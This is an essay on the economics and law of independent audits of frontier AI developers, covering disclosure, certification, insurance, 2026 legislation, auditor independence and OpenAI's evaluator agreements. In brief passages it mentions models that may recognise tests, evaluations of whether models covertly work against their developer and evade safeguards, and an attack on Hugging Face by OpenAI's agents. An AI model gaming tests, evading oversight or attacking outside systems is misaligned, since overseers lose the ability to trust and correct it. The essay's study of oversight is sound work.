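If every developer stays silent, buyers assume the average, 10%, so any developer below 10% gains by proving its figure. Buyers then know that the silent developers are between 10% and 20%, so they assume 15%, and developers below 15% gain by proving their figures too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from proof.

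Unravelling goes this far only if proof is free. If proof costs 5, developers below 10% buy it and the rest stay silent. Buyers estimate the silent group at 15%, so a developer at 12% would pay 5 to gain 3. If proof costs more than 10, nobody buys it.

One drawback of an audit for an AI developer is the risk of leaking secrets, which new methods may reduce. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a 2026 test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, an auditing research institute, on protected hardware. The hardware hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI.

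Buyers also have less reason to treat a developer's silence as a bad sign if they don't know whether it has anything to disclose. A developer that has never looked for a fault can truthfully say that it knows of none. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will weaken this excuse by requiring large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. Readers will then know if no outside evaluator was involved, but not why.

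A developer might commission an audit just to find problems it could fix. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, doubts that this motive is strong enough. In an essay summarised by MINT Lab, Apollo argues that a developer's own engineers are better placed to find the failures it already worries about. An outsider is needed for the cases the developer has least reason to examine.

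### What a certifier chooses to reveal

Auditors can influence how much buyers learn. In a 1999 model by the economist Alessandro Lizzeri, a certifier with no competitors sets its price and decides what to publish. According to the summary in *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), the certifier reveals only whether quality meets a minimal standard.

The developers in the last example show why. Suppose the certifier can learn each developer's risk at no cost. If it publishes the exact figures, its most profitable price is 5. Half the developers buy at that price, so it earns an average of 2.5 per developer.

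A certifier that gives the same certificate to every developer that pays can charge up to 10 without examining any systems. Buyers treat a certified developer as average, at 10%, but assume an uncertified one is the worst possible, at 20%. Every developer therefore pays, and the certifier earns four times as much by giving buyers no information.

This depends on buyers assuming the worst about anyone without a certificate, and on the certifier having no competitors. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition may be weak in frontier AI, where few organisations have the skills and access to audit.

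AVERI's test of Gemini partly resembled this model, though AVERI was trying out a method, not selling a certificate. It gave its results to Google in confidence, and nobody published a safety score, so customers know that Gemini was tested but not how it did.

### When buying an audit is itself evidence

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, sellers have proof that is never wrong. An auditor that sometimes makes mistakes can still separate honest developers from dishonest ones if only honest developers can expect to gain from an audit. Suppose a developer pays the fee of 5 itself, gains 20 if it passes and loses 5 if the auditor flags it.

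| | Accurate auditor | Weak auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a true claim passes | 90% | 70% |
| Chance that a false claim passes | 20% | 50% |
| Average gain to a developer with a true claim | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| Average gain to a developer with a false claim | −5 | 2.5 |

Buying an audit from the accurate auditor is evidence that a developer's claims are true, even before the result is known, because only developers with true claims gain from it. Developers with false claims also gain from hiring the weak auditor, so buying its audit is not evidence that the claims are true.

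If a pass is worth *V* and a flag costs *L*, a developer gains by buying whenever its chance of passing is above

(*L* + *c*) / (*V* + *L*)

Here that is 10/25, or 40%. The accurate auditor's two pass rates lie on either side of 40%, while both of the weak auditor's are above it.

*V* depends on what buyers believe. With the weak auditor, a pass is worth 20 only to buyers who haven't noticed that dishonest developers are buying audits too. Suppose 20% of claims are false and buyers again pay 1 for each percentage point of risk. If everyone buys an audit, a pass from the weak auditor lowers the chance of a false claim only to 15.2%, so it adds 4.8 to what buyers would pay an average developer, which is less than the fee. Developers would stop buying weak audits unless buyers had come to suspect anyone without one, as in Lizzeri's model.

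A trusted certificate has the opposite problem, because it attracts the dishonest developers it is supposed to exclude. The accurate auditor deters them from applying only if a pass is worth less than 45, and the weak auditor only if it is worth less than 15. If a pass allowed a release worth 100, a developer with a false claim would apply even to the accurate auditor, unless it would lose at least 18.75 by being flagged.

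Buyers also have to keep penalising developers that fail. Like a commissioner that relies on fines, they would struggle to commit to this, and they are even less able to bind themselves to a policy. If only honest developers bought audits, buyers would ignore flags, so a dishonest developer could fail an audit and still collect 20. Some dishonest developers will therefore probably buy audits even from a good auditor.

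### Charging developers to bet on themselves

A regulator could set these stakes deliberately. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) models a regulator that charges developers a fee to enter the market and offers them a choice of licences. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn for every possible set of test results. The developer knows how its model tends to perform, so it can choose the licence that suits it best or stay out of the market.

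The scheme works perfectly if it meets two conditions:

- No developer with a non-compliant model can expect to earn more than the fee under any licence.
- Every developer with a compliant model can expect to earn more than the fee under at least one.

Suppose a licence lets a developer earn 20 if it passes an audit and nothing if it fails. With the weak auditor, a developer with a false claim expects to earn 10 and one with a true claim expects to earn 14, so any fee from 10 to just under 14 deters only developers with false claims. With the accurate auditor, any fee from 4 to just under 18 does the same.

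So even the weak auditor can make dishonest developers exclude themselves if the fee is right. What accuracy changes is how much the honest ones keep, which is at most

*V*·(*s* − *f*)

That is 14 with the accurate auditor and 4 with the weak one. A developer that had to spend 10 to make its claim true would do so only with the accurate auditor. The fee also has an advantage over a fine because the developer pays it before the test, so no court has to collect it afterwards.

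Singh and colleagues describe each model by the distribution of evidence it produces in tests. Their main theorem is that a scheme meeting both conditions exists for a rule exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set, meaning one that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member).

Convexity matters because a licence's expected payment for a mixture of models is the average of its payments for each model. Suppose a rule requires a model to answer fewer than 2% of dangerous questions about chemistry and fewer than 2% about hacking. One model answers 2% of the chemistry questions and none about hacking, and another does the reverse, so both break the rule. But a service that sends each question to one of the two at random answers 1% of each kind, so it complies. If neither model can earn back the fee under any licence, the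 service can't either, and the scheme shuts out a compliant developer.

A safety rule would naturally limit each danger separately, but no scheme of this kind can enforce separate limits perfectly. A limit on the sum of the two rates would work, though it would let a developer offset a higher rate of one danger with a lower rate of the other.

Singh and colleagues tried their method on problems quite different from frontier safety. They tested it on fairness and on models' use of misleading features in data, where a regulator can collect plenty of evidence. They assume that this evidence reflects how a model really behaves, which could be false if the model recognises tests. They also note that the scheme alone gives developers no reason to do better than the rule requires.

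### Why an insurer would pay for accuracy

An insurer loses money if it misjudges a developer, so it has a direct interest in accurate audits. Suppose a policy pays out 300 if a safety claim turns out to be false, and the claim has a 5% chance of being false. The premium has to average 15 to cover the losses. The expected loss falls to 3.5 for a developer that passes the accurate audit, but only to 10.9 for one that passes the weak audit. An insurer could therefore undercut its rivals by 11.5 after an accurate audit, well above the fee of 5, but by only 4.1 after a weak one, which is less than the fee.

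The insurer considers only the losses it would have to pay. If the policy paid at most 100, the accurate audit would cut the insurer's expected loss by only 3.8, so the insurer wouldn't order it, even though the harm to society could be 1,000.

Bauer models what happens when an insurer backs a firm financially without inspecting it. The model covers professional firms, such as radiology groups and translation agencies, that use AI and want to prove that their staff can still catch its errors. A firm can pledge to pay damages for any error it misses. The pledge is evidence of competence because a competent firm expects to pay less often.

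An insurer can take over part of the pledge and so allow a bigger one. But an insurer that never inspects the firm charges the competent and the incompetent the same premium, so the insured part of the pledge costs them both the same and tells clients nothing. For a single certificate, the range of contract sizes over which clients can tell the two kinds of firm apart is proportional to at most

*W* + (1 + *λ*)·*q*·*K*

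where *W* is the firm's own capital, *K* is the insurer's, *q* is the chance that the insurer's audit reveals the truth, and *λ* is the insurer's markup. If *q* is zero, the insurer's capital drops out altogether, however large it is.

Developers with little to lose could run into the same problem. One with assets of 25 might ask an insurer for another 275 to put 300 at stake when it makes a safety claim. If Bauer's result carries over and the insurer charges no markup, the effective stake is only 25 without audits, 162.5 if audits reveal the truth half the time, and 300 only if they always do.

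Audits by insurers can also make the pledge unnecessary as a signal if clients find out what the insurer learned, for instance from the terms of the policy. Bauer calls the share of contracts for which a certificate is available the certification window. In his example, the window is widest with *q* at 82% when 35% of the insurer's information reaches clients, and with *q* at 15.5% when 95% does.

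Learning the truth directly doesn't make clients worse off. The insurer pays for the audit, but some of the benefits go to people who aren't its customers, so it will tend to audit less than would be best for everyone. This is theory with illustrative numbers, and nobody has yet tested it on insurers of AI.

### Can anyone insure a catastrophe?

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how insurers could cover AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, and many co-authors work for insurers and brokers. The paper recommends that insurers use audit reports when deciding whom to cover, set prices partly by scores on performance tests, and require repeated testing during the policy.

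Their reason is that past insurance claims are a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast. They estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so a price based on old losses is soon out of date. A current audit can partly make up for the lack of relevant loss data. Insurers set a precedent in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity.

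Most insurers do not yet commission AI audits. Trout and colleagues find that most of insurers' exposure to AI risk comes from older policies that do not mention AI or include its risk in the price. In surveys they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five claimed to have mature governance for autonomous agents.

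Catastrophes are harder to insure than everyday errors because insurers depend on losses not all happening at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could lead thousands of customers to file claims together. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate, but for now they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models, whose safety claims matter most here.

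Existing insurance policies also have low limits. According to Bauer, the AI liability cover that appeared in 2025 and 2026 has eight-figure limits (under $100 million) per organisation. The Illinois law counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion. An insurer with a $100 million limit would bear at most a tenth of such a loss, so it would have little reason to commission a deep audit of a claim about bioweapons.

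For extreme risks, Trout and colleagues suggest other arrangements, including catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers themselves. The mutual looks the most likely of these to commission good audits. If ten developers shared every loss equally, each would pay a tenth of the cost of a rival's false claim, so each would want the other nine audited well. But each would also have to share its secrets with a company that its competitors partly own. A government backstop could weaken the demand for audits, because an insurer that expects the state to pay for the worst losses has less reason to look for the risks that could cause them.

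### Why harm to outsiders calls for a mandate

Most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers, so they have no contract through which to demand an audit. The developer would pay more for an audit if it expected to bear more of the harm itself.

In this example, a claim has a 5% chance of being false and the release is worth 100 to the developer. The developer can order the accurate audit and hold the system back if the auditor flags a problem. The table shows the audit's value to the developer, before subtracting the fee, depending on how much of the 1,000 in harm the developer could be made to pay.

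| Most the developer could pay | Value of the accurate audit to the developer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 300 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 30.5 |

Society gains 30.5 in every case. A developer that could pay only 300 would refuse to spend 5 on an audit worth six times that to society. Customers might make up some of the difference by paying more for an audited system, but they would be paying for their own safety, not that of strangers.

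A government can close this gap by requiring audits, but then buying one no longer sets a developer apart, and only the result is informative. The requirement also covers claims that nobody doubts, where audits are worth their cost only if the prospect of one deters false claims.

### The laws and agreements of 2026

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and the similar laws in California and New York do not require audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. A developer that expects to pass an audit gives up little by accepting a mandate, and its rivals have to pay for audits too. The penalties are also low, so the companies' support isn't strong evidence that the audits will be demanding.

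A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require yearly audits of large developers, plus continuing assessment of very large ones by federally licensed organisations. The House sent the bill to committee on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed it as pending there.

California has started by regulating AI auditors, and Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license them. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the Californian measures, reports that California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 bars anyone from selling AI audits without registering.

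| Measure | Who must be audited | Who audits | How often, and with what penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act (law) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | An independent party the developer hires | Yearly from 2028; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | An independent party the developer hires | Yearly; up to $1 million per violation per day |
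| FRONTIER Act, assessments (bill) | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | A federally licensed organisation the developer hires | Reports at least every six months; up to $1 million per violation per day |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (reported as law) | Nobody | Registered auditors, if a developer wants an audit | No duty to have one |
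| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Qualified independent evaluators | The code itself carries no fines, though the EU AI Act does |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Outside auditors or evaluators | No legal penalty |

The two mandatory schemes rely on different tests. An Illinois auditor checks compliance with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good. The rules forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, so the audit should cover some safety claims directly.

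Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed organisation would have to judge whether a model's risk mitigation is acceptable. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This test is close to asking whether (1 − *p*)·*B* exceeds *p*·*H*, and the organisation would have to estimate *p*, *B* and *H* itself.

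### Would these penalties deter a false claim?

Yearly audits will often come after the release they concern, so only the fine can deter false claims. The fine can deter a false claim only if the claim is worth less to the developer than the fine multiplied by the detection rate.

For a first violation in Illinois, that limit is $800,000 with the accurate auditor and $500,000 with the weak one. For a later violation, the limits are $2.4 million and $1.5 million. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the larger fine and the accurate auditor would deter only lies worth less than half a percent of a developer's annual revenue. The state also has to win in court, because an auditor's finding doesn't trigger a fine by itself.

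Publicity may matter more to the developer than the fines. It must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, and customers who read them can leave. A developer that expects a damaging report could skip the audit, since the maximum fine for doing so is the same. Whether it does depends on what buyers would conclude from a missing report, as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

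The federal bill has stronger sanctions. A violation that continued for a year could cost $365 million. With the accurate auditor, that penalty would be enough to deter a lie worth up to $292 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed organisation that found such a risk would have to refer it within 72 hours. But the suspension power would not stop an ordinary release that rests on a doubtful claim, because the risk has to be imminent.

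Officials would also see more under the federal bill than they do in Illinois. Licensed organisations would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, and officials could ask for the supporting evidence. In Illinois, the developer sends the state a version it has redacted, which makes it harder for the state to notice a problem the developer would rather play down.

Neither the Illinois nor the federal thresholds would require an audit of a laboratory with no revenue, whatever it had spent on AI. Such start-ups may be the hardest to deter with fines. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million a year would face the federal audit but not the Illinois one.

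Other federal measures would have the government test AI systems before release. Newsday reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before they go public, if the developer agrees. This voluntary scheme depends on developers with something to hide agreeing to take part. A 2025 Senate bill would require testing by the Department of Energy and fine developers that refuse to comply at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

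### Who counts as an auditor?

The value of a mandate depends on the quality of the auditors it accepts. Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix. This resembles the "Vigilant Incentives" that Bova and colleagues recommend, since it punishes auditors for what they miss. The Act does not list raising too many false alarms as a ground for losing a licence. Auditors would therefore have a reason to flag anything doubtful, which would raise both *s* and *f* and might not improve accuracy.

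California's register could exclude bad auditors if its standards require a test of accuracy, such as having applicants search for planted faults. If the standards cover only qualifications and paperwork, an auditor with the weak auditor's error rates could register as easily as any other.

The voluntary agreements specify less. According to AVERI's description, which MINT Lab reports, companies that sign the EU code must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The White House Accord of September 2026 calls on developers to have outsiders assess their safeguards. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the self-selection example supports the complaint.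 If customers can't tell one auditor from another, a developer with a false claim will hire the weak one and gain 2.5 on average, whereas it would lose 5 with the accurate one.

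## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor can find a problem and decide not to report it. So far the detection rate *s* has depended on the auditor's methods and access, but it also depends on whom the auditor wants to please. If an auditor suppresses a share *b* of its correct findings to keep a client, the detection rate that reaches the commissioner is only

*s*·(1 − *b*)

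To deter a developer that knows its claim is false, this reported rate has to be at least *G*/(*G* + *W*). The auditor's own detection rate therefore has to be at least

*G* / ((1 − *b*)·(*G* + *W*))

If *b* is 50%, the minimum doubles. For a developer with *G* = 100 and *W* = 300, it rises from 25% to 50%. The accurate auditor must then check 62.5% of claims instead of 31%, and the weak auditor must check all of them. For a developer with only 100 to lose, the minimum rises from 50% to 100%, and neither auditor can deter it.

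Suppression would make clearances much less credible, but published flags would probably be as credible as before. An auditor usually can't tell which of its flags are mistaken, so it would probably suppress half of its false alarms too. At *p* = 20%, a commissioner who doesn't know about the suppression expects to gain 32 per audit by releasing on the accurate auditor's clearances instead of holding, but actually loses 44.

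### Shopping for a clearance

Even if auditors never suppress findings, a developer can get much the same result by privately hiring several and publishing only the most favorable report. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* flag a false claim is *s*ⁿ. With three accurate auditors that chance is 51%, the same as if a single accurate auditor suppressed 36% of its findings. With three weak auditors it is 12.5%, which is too low to deter a developer with 300 to lose.

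When one accurate auditor flags a release, the developer has good reason to order a second audit, which costs 5 and has a 20% chance of clearing a release worth 100. Shopping for a favorable result this way works less well if auditors share blind spots. A rule requiring developers to disclose every audit they order, before they know the result, would stop this kind of shopping.

Disclosure would not stop auditors from competing to be lenient. Most plans for licensed AI auditors would let developers choose and pay their auditors. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares these plans with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities shopped for the agency that would give them the best rating, which pressured agencies to be generous.

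*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of credit ratings as support for this account. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The other compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

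### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when auditors stop depending on their clients comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hires and pays. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

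The price of an audit suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while three visits to a typical textile plant, with samples and laboratory tests, cost about 40,000.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned 233 plants at random to a new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

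- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

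Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system. For fine-particle air pollution, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

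The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants in the old system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but usually did so, or threatened to, when pollution was more than ten times the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of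 the average effect, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

The re-checks make it possible to estimate *b*. In the old system, 44% of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors' reports left out about 65% of those violations. In the new system, the reports left out about 14% of violations. The table applies these shares to AI auditors and a developer with 300 to lose.

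| Share of findings suppressed | Lowest detection rate that can deter | Share of claims the accurate auditor must audit | Share of claims the weak auditor must audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| 14%, as in the new system | 29% | 36% | 58% |
| 65%, as in the old system | 71% | 89% | Cannot deter |

These shares are rough. They are net figures, and many auditors in the old system probably had no findings to suppress because they never took the measurements.

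The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus itself had an effect, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also expect the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors can accept higher pay without doing more work. If plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor will profit from a reputation for leniency even if someone re-checks a few readings.

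### What carries over to frontier AI

The reform depended on having a true answer to compare with the auditor's, which was possible because two people who measure the same chimney with the same equipment a few days apart should get similar readings. Re-checking a search for hidden objectives in a model would often measure luck or skill instead of honesty, because two teams may reasonably disagree about what they find.

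Planted faults could replace re-checks. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by the economist David Rahman in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An auditor who doesn't report a planted fault has either missed it or kept quiet about it, and either gives the commissioner reason to worry.

Random assignment is harder to copy for frontier AI audits. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in each year of the trial, and they all did the same job, but only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model, and they specialise. A random draw among four of them might send a team that studies models' internals to check a company's release records. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning or rotating auditors for periods longer than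 a year.

A small market may have one advantage, because an auditor with few rivals and a well-known name has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States haven't kept reports reliable without oversight.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. More honest reporting would probably have had less effect if the plants had expected no consequences.

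Nobody knows *b* for frontier auditors, and the Gujarat figure may be far too high. Some of these auditors have published things their clients would not have chosen to publish. For example, METR reported that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

### The case for letting developers pay

Developers that hire their own auditors can start quickly, which makes it easier to finish an audit before release. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026, when no law required it to. A government agency would first need a budget, skilled staff and a legal right of access.

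Supporters of private auditing also argue, in Weil's account, that private specialists are closer to the technology than any agency and that competition keeps their methods current. A developer may also share more with an auditor it trusts. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought under a voluntary arrangement, and an auditor imposed from outside might have had more trouble getting that access.

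These advantages could outweigh a good deal of bias. At *p* = 5%, the accurate auditor is worth 10.7 before its fee even if it suppresses 65% of its flags, while a perfectly independent weak auditor is worth nothing. Deterrence can still favour the weak auditor, because its reported detection rate would be 50%, against 28% for the accurate one. A commissioner might therefore prefer the accurate auditor, despite its bias, for help with a release decision, but the weak, independent one for deterring false claims.

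An auditor can have expertise and access without being chosen by the developer. A law could give an assigned auditor the same access, and developers could still pay for audits through a levy. The strongest reason for letting developers choose is that such a law may take years to pass.

### Changing who the auditor answers to

If a public body assigned auditors, developers could no longer shop for a lenient one, but the body would have to know which auditors were competent for which claims. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein and Gandhi, 2024) looks at nine auditing regimes in other industries to work out which parts of advanced AI governments should audit themselves and how much capacity they would need.

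Paying auditors from a central pool would also stop the fee for an audit from depending on its findings. This is less useful if developers still choose their auditors, because they can reward leniency with repeat business. If developers governed the pool, they might also favour auditors who caused them little trouble.

Auditors could instead face liability for what they fail to report. An auditor gains nothing on average by hiding a finding if

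*d*·*L* ≥ *R*

where *R* is the future business it would keep, *d* is the chance that someone discovers the omission, and *L* is what the auditor would then lose. If the client is worth 20 and *d* is 20%, the penalty has to be at least 100, or twenty times the fee for one audit. If the omission would come to light only after a disaster, and *d* is 1%, the penalty has to be 2,000. A small non-profit could never pay that, so auditors can be judgment-proof for the same reason developers can.

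A body that inspects auditors could raise *d*. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act gave a private, non-profit body the power to decide who may audit American public companies, investigate those auditors and fine them. Companies kept the right to hire their own auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors periodically, although three former heads of the financial regulator had testified in favor of doing so. Weil doubts that inspection would be enough for AI, since a government able to check auditors' technical judgments would have much less need of private auditors.

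That objection is weaker than it looks, because checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than auditing every company, and planting a fault to test an auditor is easier than finding one. An inspector would still need to be independent enough to act against an auditor that powerful companies liked.

### Paying auditors for catches or for vigilance

Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe system they find seems to solve the problem, since silence would then cost them money. The earlier discussion of deterrence noted that Bova and colleagues found that bounties fail and that "Vigilant Incentives" do better. The payments in their model show why. (The model's private regulators became auditors in the title and abstract of the Bova and colleagues journal version of 2024.)

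In the model, a good regulator costs 1 more to run than a poor one, and a poor one never catches anyone. The government offers each regulator up to 1.2 per company. Suppose AI companies behave safely only under a good regulator. If the government pays only bounties for reported violations, a good regulator deters every company, has nothing to report and loses 1. A poor regulator breaks even, so regulators stop investing in being good and companies go back to behaving unsafely.

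Under Vigilant Incentives, the good regulator keeps the 1.2 and makes 0.2. Companies misbehave under the poor one, which has to return its payment for missing them and makes nothing. More generally, with two companies racing each other, being good pays if the payment is greater than

extra cost / (1 − *q*²)

where *q* is the poor regulator's detection rate. The square appears because a regulator facing two unsafe companies keeps its payment only if it catches both. If the poor regulator caught half of the unsafe companies, a payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough, and the government would have to offer more than 1.33. Very generous payments have a drawback of their own, since they sustain strict regulation even where the risk is too low to justify it.

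Vigilant Incentives can still break down. If companies become safe out of habit, a poor regulator has nothing unsafe to miss, so it keeps its whole payment and earns more than a good one. Regulators then let their standards slip, and some companies notice. Planted faults would help here too, because an auditor would have something to find even when every developer was honest.

### Insurers as the client

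Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and letting insurers commission the audits. An insurer that overreacts to a false alarm can lose a customer to a rival, so it has reason to care about false alarms as well as missed faults.

Weil points to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars, including on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Fire insurers set up Underwriters Laboratories, but it now takes its fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests. Weil argues that manufacturer funding works there because the people who buy a faulty appliance are usually the ones it harms, so they insist on honest tests. Much of the harm from frontier AI falls on people other than the buyers.

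Weil concedes that for an extreme catastrophe, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests charging every frontier developer a share of the damages from a catastrophe any of them causes, as American law does with nuclear reactor owners. For the claims that matter most here, insurers seem useful alongside public assignment or inspection, but a poor replacement for it.

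### What the 2026 agreements allow auditors to do

Who controls an audit can matter as much as who pays for it. METR says it worked under a confidentiality agreement when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve what it published. OpenAI could therefore have removed material, though this doesn't show that it did.

Anthropic then promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Anthropic has since given METR's researchers that access, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*. An opinion piece in Financial Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario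 Amodei, wants evaluators to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and that OpenAI has also called for editorial independence.

OpenAI's agreements of November 16 set different terms for each organisation. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of them.

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits on evidence and publication |
|---|---|---|
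| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI picks the staff it may interview; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run; the scope of a second assessment is not yet settled |
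| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

OpenAI will supply the tools and computing power for Apollo's and Transluce's tests, which is a subsidy even if it pays no fee. Goodfire has the closest commercial tie to OpenAI, which considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire turned the offer down.

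Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can limit what Apollo publishes, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

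That last right reduces *b* for anything Apollo finds, because readers can treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. But it doesn't help with problems Apollo never gets to see, and those lower *s*. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions the two have agreed on, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). Apollo can't detect a problem outside those limits, however honest it is.

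Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that this falls well short of the access Altman promised. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) thezvi agrees, noting that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, but welcomes the agreements as a voluntary first step. OpenAI also calls them a first phase and says they support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro.

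The Financial Express piece, by an investor, suggests settling disputes over publication by letting companies correct errors and point out security risks, while an independent reviewer decides what to withhold. The public version would always state the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redaction and whether there was any serious disagreement. Such a reviewer would remove the developer's control over *b* without requiring anyone to publish instructions for misusing a model.

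### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's team.

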